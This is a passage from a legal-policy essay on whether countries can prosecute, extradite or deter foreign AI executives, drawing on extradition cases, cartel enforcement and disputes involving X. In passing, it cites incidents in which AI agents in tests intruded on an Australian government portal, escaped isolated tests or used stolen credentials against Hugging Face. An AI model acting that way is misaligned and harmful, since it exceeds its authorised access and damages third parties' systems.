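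Harm in the prosecuting country seems the best basis for jurisdiction over a failure to put a safeguard in place, because it does not depend on where the executive was. For a failure to report, the place where the report was due makes more sense. If a legislature wrote both rules into the offence, prosecutors would not have to argue about where an omission took place.

### Can an executive know every country's law?

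Developers offer their products in well over a hundred countries, and no executive can know the criminal law of all of them. If Australia can imprison someone in California for a missing safeguard, other countries can claim the same power for very different purposes. Thailand punishes insults to its king with three to fifteen years in prison. A Thai prosecutor could argue that an American executive failed to stop a chatbot from insulting the king to users in Bangkok, and that the harm occurred in Thailand.

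American courts have partly answered the fairness objection. In *United States v. Al Kassar* (2011), an arms dealer argued that he could not have expected prosecution in the United States. The appeals court held that he had fair warning if he would reasonably have understood that his conduct was criminal and could lead to prosecution somewhere. Deliberate hacking easily meets that standard because it is a crime almost everywhere. But the standard would not justify punishing an executive for breaking a monitoring rule that existed only in Australia. The foreign-law defence protects people in that position, and a parliament that removed it would have to give them fair warning some other way.

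The usual reply is that a company that sells to Australians can be expected to find out what Australian law requires. Australia's High Court gave a similar answer in *Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002), when it let a Melbourne businessman sue an American publisher over an article uploaded in New Jersey. Dow Jones argued that it would have to consider the defamation law of every country. The court replied that a publisher usually knows whom it is writing about and can work out from that which country's law matters. *Gutnick* was a civil case, and a court should require clearer warning before sending someone to prison, but a developer with millions of paying users in Australia can afford legal advice there.

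This reply is stronger for a chief executive, who can decide whether to do business in Australia, than for a research manager, who may not know where the company's customers live. It is also stronger for products than for internal tests. OpenAI's experimental model had no Australian customers, and the company's sales in Australia had nothing to do with the intrusion. But OpenAI had a more direct reason to expect contact with Australian computers, because it had given the model a question about government spending in Victoria. A developer whose agent escaped from an isolated test and attacked a server in a country nobody had mentioned would have had no such reason to expect it.

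## Can prosecutors get hold of an executive who is abroad?

Even if Australian law applied to a manager in San Francisco, Australian police would have to ask the American government for help obtaining documents held in the United States, and then ask it to extradite the manager. The American government could refuse both requests. Prosecutors have tried to reach executives of chemical, car and internet companies in other countries, and the results have often depended more on where the executive chose to travel than on the evidence.

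### Getting the documents

OpenAI presumably keeps its internal records of the Medicare test in the United States, where Australian police cannot search an office. They would have to use mutual legal assistance, the formal system through which one country gathers evidence for another's criminal case. The Attorney-General's Department in Canberra would send a request to the US Justice Department's Office of International Affairs. If that office agreed to help, American prosecutors could ask a federal judge to order OpenAI to produce the records.

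Getting legal help from another government under a treaty is slow. In 2013, a review group set up by President Barack Obama estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer requests for such help. Treaties also usually let a government refuse if it considers the case political or thinks that helping would harm its essential interests.

Since January 2024, Australian authorities have had a faster way to get data, under an agreement that lets them send orders directly to American communications companies. They may not use it to target American citizens or anyone located in the United States, so it can help police investigate a suspect in Sydney who uses an American email account, but not an American executive. It also covers only offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, which excludes the Australian offence of unauthorised access to restricted data,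 where the maximum is two.

The developer may be a better source, because a company can shorten its own case by helping prosecutors pursue someone else. Ian Norris was chief executive of Morgan Crucible, a British company that took part in fixing the prices of carbon products in the United States. The UK Supreme Court's *Norris v Government of United States of America* (2010) records that Morgan and a subsidiary reached a plea bargain with American prosecutors and paid fines of $1 million and $10 million. Most of Morgan's senior staff received immunity from prosecution, but Norris did not. An AI developer's board might accept a similar bargain, especially if the executive had already left.

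### From charge to surrender

Once they had enough evidence, Australian prosecutors would charge the manager and obtain an arrest warrant from an Australian court. The Australian government would then send an extradition request to the US State Department. The duty to grant such requests comes from treaties, because international law imposes no general duty, as Lord Phillips explained in Norris's case. Australia has an extradition treaty with the United States.

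An American judge would then hold a hearing, which is much narrower than a trial. Australia would have to show that the treaty covered the offence and that there was probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the manager had committed it. If the judge was satisfied, the Secretary of State would make the final decision on whether to extradite. The manager could also ask other courts to review the detention, which can add years.

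If the United States surrendered the manager, Australia could normally try them only for the offences that the United States had accepted. Prosecutors could not secure an extradition on a hacking charge and then add a charge of unsafe testing that the American judge had rejected.

Extradition also works only against people. If Australia's proposed failure-to-prevent offence applied only to companies, a conviction might lead to a large fine, but there would be nobody to extradite.

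### Ian Norris and dual criminality

The hardest legal test for a new kind of offence is usually dual criminality, the rule that the conduct must be a crime in both the country requesting extradition and the country receiving the request. In Norris's case, the rule blocked extradition on one charge but not on another.

American prosecutors accused Norris of fixing prices between 1989 and 2000 and of obstructing the investigation. A grand jury indicted him in September 2004, and police arrested him in Britain in January 2005. Britain did not make price-fixing a specific crime until the Enterprise Act 2002. The High Court held in 2007 that the older offence of conspiracy to defraud covered it, but in March 2008 the House of Lords disagreed, holding that a secret agreement to fix prices was not a crime under the older law unless it also involved conduct such as fraud, violence or intimidation.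 Britain therefore could not extradite Norris for price-fixing, although the same conduct would have been a crime there by the time the United States asked for him.

The judges compared Norris's alleged conduct with English law and ignored the name of the American offence. This helped the prosecutors with their other charges, which alleged that Norris had told staff to hide or destroy documents and had approved a script of false explanations for people whom investigators might question. Norris argued that he could not be extradited for obstructing an investigation into something that was not itself extraditable. WilmerHale's commentary *Destruction of Documents May Constitute Grounds for Extradition to United States* (2008) explains that he lost this argument because obstructing an equivalent investigation by a British authority would have been a crime in Britain.

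Norris then argued that extradition would breach his right to family life. He was in his sixties and in poor health, and his wife was too unwell to go with him. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in February 2010. According to the court's official summary, *Norris (Appellant) v Government of the United States of America (Respondent)* (2010), the consequences for a family have to be "exceptionally serious" before they outweigh the public interest in extradition.

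Britain surrendered Norris on 23 March 2010, according to Morgan Lewis (2014), more than five years after his arrest. A jury in Philadelphia convicted him on one count. The court sentenced him to 18 months in prison and fined him $25,000, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former CEO of the Morgan Crucible Co. Sentenced to Serve 18 Months* (2010). He had resisted extradition for more than three times the length of his prison sentence.

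### Would an Australian AI offence pass the test?

American courts also look at conduct. In *Collins v. Loisel* (1922), the US Supreme Court said that the two countries' offences need not have the same name or scope, as long as the particular act is criminal in both. The American offence can come from federal or state law.

Suppose Australia made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to approve a high-risk AI test without live monitoring, and charged an American executive in San Francisco. Neither California nor federal law has a matching crime. If Australia's extradition request alleged only the approval, an American judge would have to reject it, even if the executive had admitted giving that approval.

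The answer could change if the request alleged that the agents had shut down a hospital's network, that a patient had died and that emails showed the executive had known of the danger. In California, the same approval might then amount to involuntary manslaughter. The Australian offence might not require a death or any knowledge of the risk, but an American judge might consider those facts anyway. In *Norris*, the House of Lords was willing to consider alleged facts that were relevant to the matching British offence, though not facts included merely as background. Australian prosecutors would be safer still charging the executive with manslaughter, if they could prove it.

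Hacking is a crime in both countries, but extradition in the Medicare case might still fail because the maximum American sentence is too short. American extradition treaties typically require that an offence carry more than a year in prison in both countries. The basic American offence of obtaining information from a computer without authorisation carries at most one year for a first offender. The maximum rises to five years if, for example, the accused acted for commercial advantage or the information was worth more than $5,000. Aggregate statistics about skin medicines would be hard to value that highly, so Australia would probably have to argue that OpenAI acted for commercial advantage because it was training a commercial product.

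*Norris* suggests that Australia would have a better chance of getting hold of an executive who covered up an incident. For example, a regulator in Canberra might ask what an agent had taken from a government server, and an executive in California might order staff to delete the logs. Destroying evidence to obstruct an official investigation is a crime in the United States, even if the testing rule under investigation has no American equivalent. Missing a deadline to report the incident would be harder to match to an American crime, because California enforces its own reporting deadline with civil penalties.

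A Canadian judge reasoned similarly about Meng Wanzhou, chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei. Canadian police arrested her in Vancouver in December 2018 at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran and putting the bank at risk of breaching American sanctions. Canada had no comparable sanctions at the time, but the judge held in 2020 that the essence of the allegation was fraud, which is a crime in Canada. An AI executive who lied to investors or customers about the results of a safety test could face the same argument almost anywhere.

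### Bhopal

Indian police arrested Warren Anderson, chief executive of the American company Union Carbide, after the Bhopal gas leak, but they released him on bail and he left the country. The leak happened in December 1984, when a pesticide plant run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary released toxic gas over the city. Anderson flew to Bhopal within days. The official count of immediate deaths is 2,259, and other estimates are much higher.

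Anderson never returned to India. Indian prosecutors charged him with culpable homicide, and a court in Bhopal declared him a fugitive in 1992, but India did not formally ask for his extradition until 2003. The United States refused the following year, saying the request did not meet the treaty's requirements. He died in Florida in 2014, aged 92.

In June 2010 a court in Bhopal convicted seven Indian former officials of the subsidiary of causing death by negligence. It sentenced them to two years in prison and released them on bail. No court ever decided whether Anderson was personally to blame for the leak, and he might have been acquitted. But he lived in the United States, so he did not have to answer the charges as the officials living in India did.

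### Executives who travelled

The Volkswagen emissions scandal is a closer comparison because American prosecutors pursued two German citizens over the same fraud. Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, took a holiday in Florida even though he knew about the investigation. Federal agents arrested him at Miami airport in January 2017 as he was about to fly home. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to seven years in prison. Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive, was in Germany when American prosecutors announced charges against him in 2018. Germany's constitution forbids extraditing German citizens except to other EU countries and international courts, so he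 was safe from extradition to the United States as long as he stayed in Germany. German prosecutors also charged him, but his trial opened only in September 2024 and soon stopped because of his health.

Germany's rule does not protect foreigners. Romano Pisciotti, an Italian businessman wanted in the United States for price-fixing, was changing planes in Frankfurt in June 2013 when German police arrested him. Germany extradited him in April 2014. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the US Justice Department's antitrust division secured the extradition of four people in about four years, including Pisciotti and Norris. Extraditing a business executive is therefore possible, but it was still rare in 2014.

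French police arrested Pavel Durov, the chief executive of the messaging app Telegram, when he landed in Paris in August 2024. Investigating judges placed him under formal investigation over alleged complicity in crimes that people had committed using the app. They also barred him from leaving France, a restriction they later lifted. Telegram has its headquarters in Dubai, but French police did not need Dubai's help to arrest Durov because he had travelled to France.

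Lawfare doubts that France would have arrested Elon Musk as it did Durov, partly because Durov is a French citizen and Musk is an American. Foreign citizenship alone would not have protected Musk, just as it did not protect Schmidt in Miami. But citizenship affects which government will object to an arrest, and a French prosecutor has more to fear from an objection by the US government than by most others.

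Surprise also helps prosecutors make an arrest. French authorities had not announced that they wanted Durov. An executive who learns of a warrant can cancel the trip, so a prosecutor who wants to make an arrest has a reason to keep the charge secret, even though publicity would warn other executives.

### Trying an executive who is not there

Some countries allow trials in absentia, which are held without the accused present. In 2006 teenagers in Turin bullied a disabled classmate and uploaded a video of it to Google's video service. Italian prosecutors charged Google employees personally. In February 2010 a court in Milan convicted three executives in their absence of breaching Italian privacy law and gave each a six-month suspended sentence. An appeal court acquitted them in December 2012, and Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals a year later.

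Italy needed no help from the United States to hold this trial, and the executives took the charges seriously enough to defend themselves through lawyers. But if the court had sentenced them to prison and they had stayed in the United States, Italy would still have had to request their extradition. The conviction might not have helped much, because American courts often treat a conviction in absentia as only an accusation, so the requesting country still has to show probable cause. Under European human rights law, a person convicted in absentia can also ask for a new trial unless they knowingly gave up the right to attend.

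Australia could not easily copy the Italian approach. Its courts, like American ones, rarely begin a trial for a serious offence without the accused. In *Crosby v. United States* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that the federal rules prohibit a trial if the accused is absent when it starts. To allow such trials for AI executives, an Australian parliament would have to weaken a protection that also applies to people accused of murder.

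### The French investigation of Elon Musk

French prosecutors are trying to question Musk, who controls the social network X and the developer of its chatbot, Grok, but he has not come to them. They first investigated suspicions that X had manipulated its algorithms and fraudulently extracted data, then widened the investigation to include suspected complicity in distributing child pornography, and the creation of sexual deepfakes with Grok. They searched X's offices in France in February 2026 and summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April. According to Fortune (2026), they also linked some of the suspected conduct to the planned stock market listing of the company formed by merging SpaceX and xAI.

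The French authorities needed American help to obtain evidence from the United States, though not to carry out the search. On 17 April the US Justice Department's Office of International Affairs reportedly refused that help in a letter to them. Reuters' *US Justice Department refuses to assist French probe into Musk’s X* relies on the Wall Street Journal, which had seen the letter. Reuters could not verify it independently. The Paris prosecutor's office said it had no knowledge of any such letter, according to Reuters' *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*.

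Two objections in the reported letter would not apply equally well to an AI safety case. The department argued that France was using criminal law to regulate free expression, contrary to the First Amendment to the US Constitution. That argument would make little sense in defence of a developer whose AI agents had hacked a hospital. The department also accused France of using a prosecution to regulate an American company's business. An American official could make the same objection to an Australian law on how developers in California run their tests.

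Musk did not attend on 20 April. The prosecutors had already said that the investigation could continue without X's executives, and in May they passed it to investigating judges. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), they asked the judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. In France, formal investigation means that a judge has found serious or consistent evidence against a suspect, but it may never lead to a trial. The judges can summon the suspects to place them under formal investigation. If they do not come, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as being placed under formal investigation.

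An arrest warrant would also restrict where Musk could travel. French judges could turn it into a European arrest warrant, which the other 26 EU members would generally have to carry out. For a list of serious offences that includes computer crime and the sexual exploitation of children, courts in those countries do not check whether the conduct is also a crime under their own law if the maximum sentence is at least three years. A trip to Berlin or Dublin could then be as risky for him as a trip to Paris, though he could still live and work in the United States.

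Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk* that in late August Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was using a new book to call for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. This suggests that the judges had not yet done so, and news outlets do not appear to have reported a decision since.

American authorities are divided about Grok. According to Reuters' *La Virginie et l'Oregon poursuivent SpaceX d'Elon Musk*, Virginia and Oregon sued the company, by then part of SpaceX, in November for allegedly profiting from a feature that generated sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. Both are civil suits under consumer protection law, and in Reuters' account neither names Musk as the target. The suits make it harder to dismiss the French concern about such images as hostility to free speech. But a state attorney general who sympathised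 with the French could not send Musk to France, because only the federal government can extradite someone to a foreign country.

### What decides custody

Nationality would not be the main obstacle to extraditing the heads of American developers. The United States extradites its own citizens, and a federal statute allows the Secretary of State to surrender an American even where the treaty does not require it. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, surrendered Norris. China forbids the extradition of its citizens, and Australia never ratified the extradition treaty the two countries signed in 2007, so the head of a Chinese developer could ignore an Australian warrant for as long as he stayed in China.

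An American executive's best protection against a new Australian offence would be the lack of a matching American one, because an extradition request would fail in court before reaching the Secretary of State. If Australia charged manslaughter or the destruction of evidence, the case might get past the judge, and the American government's attitude would then matter most. It has good reasons to help a close ally, especially since it wants Australia to extradite people to the United States, but the Justice Department reportedly would not even help France, another ally, arrange interviews. American officials would probably be more willing to surrender an executive accused of something both countries have long treated as a crime than one accused of breaking a rule the United States has chosen not to adopt.

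Prosecutors can get around a home government's refusal to extradite an executive by having the executive arrested while travelling, but the home government may still influence the outcome. After Canada arrested Meng, China detained two Canadians. She spent almost three years on bail in Vancouver, fighting extradition, until American prosecutors agreed to defer her prosecution in September 2021. She flew home to China, which released the two Canadians at the same time. The United States never got her into an American courtroom, even though Canada had arrested her and a Canadian judge had accepted that the offences matched.

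## Does the threat still deter an executive who stays abroad?

Deterrence depends on what an executive expects when making the decision. A manager in San Francisco about to approve a risky test may never have read an extradition treaty, but will have some idea of whether Australia could put them in prison.

### The expected sanction, step by step

An executive goes to prison only if someone detects the offence, prosecutors bring a charge, police take the executive into custody and a court convicts. Multiplying the probabilities of these four steps by the length of the sentence gives the expected time in prison. The figures below are invented for illustration. "At home" means the executive lives in the prosecuting country.

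| Step | At home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Charge, if detected | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Custody, if charged | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Conviction, if in custody | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sentence, if convicted | 60 months | 60 months |
| Expected time in prison | 3.24 months | 0.18 months |

The executive at home faces an expected 14 weeks in prison, while the executive abroad faces five or six days, solely because he or she is less likely to be taken into custody. To offset that difference, a legislature would have to raise the sentence from five years to 90. Even that would probably fail, because criminologists have found that lengthening already long sentences deters few people.

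The table probably overstates the expected prison time in the cross-border case, because it includes only the border's effect on custody. If the evidence is in another country, prosecutors will also find it harder to bring a charge. Halving the chance of a charge would halve the expected time in prison again, to less than three days.

### Costs that begin with the charge

Being charged has unpleasant consequences even for an executive who is never tried. In the illustration, the chance of a charge is one in ten (0.5 × 0.2) wherever the executive lives. Once charged, the executive at home faces an expected prison term of 32.4 months, compared with 1.8 months for the executive abroad. If the other consequences of a charge were as bad as three months in prison, they would outweigh the expected prison term for the executive abroad but amount to less than a tenth of it for the executive at home.

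Legal fees are one such consequence. The law professors Robert Lande and Joshua Davis valued a year in prison at $2 million, a figure they thought was too high. Three officials at the US Justice Department's antitrust division, Werden, Hammond and Barnett (2012), disagreed in *Deterrence and Detection of Cartels*, writing that they believed some defendants had spent more than $2 million on lawyers to try to avoid prison. At $2 million a year, 1.8 months in prison for the executive abroad is equivalent to $300,000, and 32.4 months for the executive at home is equivalent to $5.4 million. A $2 million legal bill would therefore outweigh the prison term for the executive abroad but not for the one at home. But the developer will often pay the bill, so it may not deter either executive much.

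Founders may worry more about investors than about prison. Suppose a founder owns $10 billion of a developer's shares and would pay $100 million to avoid a year in prison. At that rate, avoiding 1.8 months is worth $15 million, while a 1 per cent fall in the share price would cost the founder $100 million. Investors might not react, though, if they thought the case would never come to trial.

An executive who stays abroad to avoid prosecution loses the freedom to travel, and nobody else can bear that loss for them. The best evidence of how much people mind it comes from American cases against cartels, in which competing companies secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. In *Charting New Waters in International Cartel Prosecutions* (2006), Scott Hammond, then a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department, explained that American border officials watch for foreign executives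 who ignore an indictment. Since 2001, he wrote, the department had also put them on Interpol's list of red notices, which many countries treat as grounds for an arrest. An executive whose own government refuses extradition therefore still risks arrest when travelling to other countries.

If these executives pleaded guilty and cooperated, Hammond's department could also give them a written assurance that the conviction would not stop them from visiting the United States. The day before his speech, prosecutors had filed cases against four Korean memory-chip executives. All four had plea agreements that included this assurance and recommended prison terms of five to eight months.

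These four men apparently preferred several months in an American prison to life as fugitives. If being a fugitive is as bad as six months in prison, it raises the expected sanction for the executive abroad from 0.18 to 0.78 months. Doubling the sentence would then add 0.18 months, while doubling the chance of a charge would add 0.78.

Six months may be too high an estimate for an AI executive. The Koreans also wanted to avoid a longer sentence if police caught them later, and their employers may have pressed them to settle. A chip salesman may need to visit American customers, while the head of an American developer could manage without visiting Australia. A red notice would reach well beyond Australia, but other governments could choose to ignore it.

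Relying on the charge to deter people is also unfair to the innocent, who face the same consequences as the guilty without a trial to clear them. American courts often refuse to hear a fugitive's objections to an indictment. Cartel Capers, an antitrust blog, argues that foreign defendants should at least be able to challenge whether the indictment is valid on its face. A government that expected never to get custody of the defendant might also check its evidence less carefully, since no jury would see it.

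### Who came and who stayed away

As of March 1999, no foreign national had served time in an American prison for taking part in an international cartel. Hammond counted 20 who had by 2006, and more than 40 in a later speech, *The Evolution of Criminal Antitrust Enforcement Over the Last Two Decades* (2010). According to an official's remarks published by the California Lawyers Association, 56 defendants living abroad received prison sentences over eight years, compared with 34 over the previous ten.

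Very few of these cases involved extradition. By January 2020, the Antitrust Division had convicted only seven foreign executives after extradition proceedings, according to a footnote in Morgan Lewis' *Antitrust Division Secures Conviction Against Extradited Foreign Executive*. Most of the others must have come to the United States by agreement.

Foreign executives had reasons to come to the United States besides being able to travel again. Before 1999, prosecutors had offered some of them deals with no prison time, because just getting them to the country was considered an achievement. Even after those deals ended, foreign executives who came voluntarily normally received shorter sentences until at least 2007, according to a lawyer cited in a column from Competition Policy International (2016). A company's settlement also usually protected its staff from prosecution, but prosecutors could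 exclude people who refused to cooperate. Samsung's settlement in the memory-chip case excluded seven employees.

Many other executives stayed away. Connor, in *CPI Cartel Column*, found that 66 of 355 people indicted in the United States for international price-fixing (19 per cent) were known or apparent fugitives. The share among foreigners was presumably higher, since his figures include Americans.

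Prosecutors had less success in the investigation into car-parts makers. Autoblog (2014) reported that 20 Japanese executives were out of reach of the American authorities. Law360's *DOJ Is Losing The Battle To Prosecute Foreign Executives* (2015) found that foreign executives indicted in that investigation almost always refused to come to the United States, and that the Justice Department had not yet extradited any of them. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2020) thought it reasonable for Japanese executives to expect that Japan would not hand them over, because the Tokyo High Court has broad discretion to refuse. The firm found it "curious" that a significant number had gone to prison in the United States anyway.

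The outcomes for the two groups are less contradictory than they seem. Executives who made a deal had usually agreed to appear by the time prosecutors charged them, while those indicted without a deal had already decided to fight or stay at home. For someone in the second group, a one in twenty chance of custody is plausible.

Romano Pisciotti's case shows how much that chance depends on travel. Pisciotti, an Italian, had managed a business that sold marine hose, which is used to transfer oil to and from tankers. A grand jury indicted him, but the court kept the indictment secret, and almost three years later German police arrested him while he was changing planes in Frankfurt. After his extradition, he pleaded guilty and received two years in prison and a $50,000 fine, with credit for the nine months he had spent in German custody, according to Mondaq's *First Person Extradited from Europe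 to the United States*. He later challenged Germany's policy of protecting only its own citizens from extradition, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that Germany could treat him differently from a German, provided it had first given Italy the chance to prosecute him.

If each foreign trip carries a 2 per cent risk of arrest, an executive who makes 50 trips has a 64 per cent chance of being arrested, while one who never leaves home may face almost no risk. A charged executive must therefore either risk prison or give up foreign travel.

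Executives can make that choice only if they know about the charge. A secret indictment like Pisciotti's makes an arrest easier, but it does not deter the executive from traveling until someone reveals it.

### Did cartels avoid the American market?

Most of this evidence concerns what executives did after prosecutors charged them. It is harder to establish whether the threat of prison affected their original decisions. Hammond claimed in 2006 that it had, saying his division had uncovered cartels that fixed prices in Europe, Asia and elsewhere but not in the United States "solely because the executives decided it was not worth the risk of ...". Some of these cartels' members already sold in the United States, and in some cases it was the largest market available to them.

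If this is right, it is the strongest evidence that a prison threat can influence people who make decisions abroad. But Hammond named no cartel and did not say how many there were. He said the cartel members had given this explanation and his investigators had verified it, but he did not describe how. Those members had an obvious reason to tell American prosecutors that they had never targeted Americans. Hammond's division also wanted to show its policy of seeking prison sentences worked.

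Even honest executives might struggle to say which American penalty had worried them. Victims of a cartel can sue in the United States for three times their losses, and Werden and colleagues report that victims' lawyers recovered more than $5 billion in cartel cases between 1990 and 2007. A company could have stayed out of the American market to avoid those lawsuits even if its executives had faced no risk of prison.

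Other cartels did target the United States, including one led by the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche that fixed vitamin prices worldwide for nearly ten years. That is weak evidence against Hammond, because the cartel operated in the 1990s, before any foreign executive had gone to prison in the United States for price-fixing, and its members had little reason to expect to be the first. Secret recordings of another cartel from the same decade, which fixed the price of the animal-feed additive lysine, show its members mocking the authorities.

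The car-parts cartels are a better test. Several continued for most of the 2000s and covered parts for cars sold in the United States, even though American prisons had already held Japanese, German and British executives, so the threat did not deter everyone. Officials and academics have also argued about whether companies reoffend. Connor claimed that repeat offending was common and growing rapidly, and Werden, Hammond and Barnett (2011) replied in *Recidivism Eliminated* that this was not true of American enforcement since 1999. But that dispute is about companies that had already been caught, so it cannot show how many executives abroad the threat of prison deterred in the first place.

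Hammond's evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that some executives abroad took the risk of an American prison seriously. AI executives might not respond to an Australian threat in the same way. Few large companies can ignore the American market, and the American threat became credible only after years of visible imprisonments, whereas Australia has never imprisoned an AI executive.

Cartels could also leave one country out, because they knew where each shipment was going. An AI developer has less control over where its agents go. A threat of prosecution might persuade it to tell them to stay off Australian government websites during tests. This would be an easy and useful precaution, but many Australian organisations keep data on servers abroad, and an agent that gets around a website's access controls may also ignore an instruction about where to look.

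### Brazil's block on X

A government that cannot arrest an executive may threaten someone it can arrest. Brazil tried this in a dispute with the social network X in 2024. In April, Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, opened an inquiry into Elon Musk, who had said that X would restore accounts the court had ordered it to block. Musk was in the United States and kept defying the court. In August, X published an order in which Moraes threatened to fine and arrest the company's legal representative in Brazil if X did not comply.

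X closed its Brazilian office on 17 August, saying it wanted to protect its staff, but its service remained available. Brazilian law requires foreign companies operating there to have a representative, so Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new one. When it did not, on 30 August he ordered internet providers to block X nationwide. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet service owned by SpaceX, another of Musk's companies.

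X gave in within weeks. It reappointed the same lawyer as its representative, blocked the disputed accounts and paid fines of about 28.6 million reais (roughly $5 million). Moraes unblocked X on 8 October, after 39 days.

The threat of arrest led X to remove the person threatened, but not to change its decisions about the user accounts. It changed those only after it had lost millions of Brazilian users and the court had taken money from its bank accounts and Starlink's. Musk faced no realistic prospect of arrest unless he travelled to Brazil. The episode is therefore better evidence that pressure on a company's business works than that personal criminal liability does.

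The X case suggests that a local representative can be useful even if the court doesn't use that person as leverage over the company. A court needs someone to receive its orders, and X restored that channel when it reappointed its lawyer. Moraes could have insisted on a representative without threatening to arrest one.

### Resident officers and the wrong defendant

India requires large social media companies to always have a senior employee living in the country who can be held personally liable. The rules, issued in 2021, apply to companies with more than five million registered users in India. This employee, the chief compliance officer, can be liable in proceedings over users' posts if they fail to make sure the company meets its legal duties, but they must first have a chance to respond.

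Twitter, as X was then called, was slow to comply. It first gave the job to a temporary worker hired through a contractor, and the Delhi High Court objected that the rules required a senior employee. Meanwhile, police in Uttar Pradesh summoned the head of Twitter's Indian business, Manish Maheshwari, over a video that users had shared. He argued that the Indian company had no control over content on the platform. The Karnataka High Court quashed the summons in July 2021, and the following month Twitter moved him to a job in the United States. By then the Indian government had accepted that Twitter had made the required appointments.

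An earlier case in Brazil showed that such a threat can fall on the wrong person. In March 2016 police in São Paulo arrested Diego Dzodan, a Facebook vice-president, because WhatsApp had not handed over messages that a court wanted in a drug case. Facebook owned WhatsApp but said the two operated separately, and WhatsApp said it could not provide messages it did not have. A higher court freed Dzodan the next day.

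Threatening local staff can still change decisions at headquarters. In September 2021, as Russia's parliamentary election began, Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The Russian authorities had reportedly threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia. Managers in California gave way even though Russia could not arrest them, presumably because they did not want their colleagues to go to prison. A democratic government should be reluctant to copy this method, since it works by endangering people who did not make the decision.

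The same objection applies to an AI law that holds a resident officer in Sydney responsible for a developer's safety. In the earlier illustration, the expected prison time was 1.8 months for a charged executive in San Francisco and 32.4 months for a charged officer living in Australia. The officer would face a threat 18 times as heavy, even without ever having seen the test plan, and would be the obvious person to charge if prosecutors were under pressure to charge somebody.

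A resident officer could fairly be held responsible for duties that someone in Sydney can carry out, such as answering the regulator, preserving documents and passing on incident reports. In the Medicare case, such an officer would have known which agency to call and would not have sent the report to a public inbox. But OpenAI's security team knew about the intrusion for at least 29 days before the company told Services Australia, and an officer whom headquarters had not told could not have reported it sooner. The duty to tell the officer would have to fall on people in San Francisco, so the problem of deterring people abroad would remain.

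The EU AI Act also requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU for their general-purpose models. The representative keeps technical documents and deals with the authorities. If it believes the developer is violating its duties, it must resign and tell the EU's AI Office. The representative does not face prison under the Act, which makes the job easier to fill but gives the authorities less power over the developer.

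### Can a developer escape by leaving?

A developer that disliked Australia's law could withdraw its products. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021 over a proposed law that would make it pay publishers, and restored it after the government agreed to amendments. Google threatened to withdraw its search engine over the same law but never did. In March 2023 OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy after the data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. The service returned about four weeks later with changes to its privacy information and age checks. Companies can use withdrawal to bargain, but they lose customers to competitors that stay.

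A company can reasonably avoid liability for a product by withdrawing it from Australia, because a chatbot that Australians cannot use is unlikely to give them dangerous advice. But withdrawing ChatGPT would not have prevented the Medicare intrusion, because OpenAI's unreleased model needed only an internet connection to reach the portal. OpenAI's experimental agents could still reach Australian servers the same way.

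A national block would not reliably stop AI agents either. Internet providers can prevent Australians from opening a company's website and could reject traffic from the company's known addresses. But an agent may connect through a rented cloud server whose address many businesses share, or through a computer it has broken into. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials, so they did not always look like outsiders.

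If the developer left Australia, the country would also have less influence over it. Australian courts would have no local service to block, staff to question or bank accounts to freeze. Brazil could put pressure on X because X wanted to return. A developer that had left for good could ignore a block, and Australia would have lost a popular product while remaining exposed to the developer's tests.

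Moving staff costs a developer less than leaving Australia. It could transfer its Australian managers overseas, as Twitter did with Maheshwari, and employ only sales staff in Sydney. A chief executive who travels constantly might also hand the power to approve tests to a colleague who rarely leaves California. The chief executive would be safer from arrest but would know less about the company's most dangerous work, which is the opposite of what the law intended.

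Moving the whole company to avoid prosecution at home would be much harder. The largest developers depend on thousands of engineers and on data centres that take years to build, and the United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips to some of the countries an executive might choose. These obstacles make an American law harder to escape by relocating, but they don't help an Australian law, because the executives it is meant to reach already live elsewhere.

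### Trade retaliation and data centres

A country that prosecutes an American executive could also face retaliation from the US government. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services that would have fallen mainly on American technology companies, and Canada cancelled the tax two days later. In July he raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50 per cent, citing Brazil's treatment of American social media companies and its prosecution of the former president, Jair Bolsonaro. The US Treasury also imposed sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the judge overseeing the Bolsonaro case, freezing any assets he had in the United States. A panel of Brazil's Supreme Court still convicted Bolsonaro in September, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions on Moraes in December.

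Canada and Brazil responded differently, so retaliation does not always work, but a prosecutor considering charges against the head of a leading American developer would have to expect retaliation. Australia has already angered the Trump administration with its ban on social media accounts for under-16s and its levies on platforms that carry news, and American officials have called its user-safety plans "censorship", according to a Reuters report in TimesLIVE. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told Reuters that Australian ministers either did not expect a backlash or had decided that public concern about AI justified the risk. He was speaking about regulation, and criminal charges against an American citizen would probably provoke a stronger reaction.

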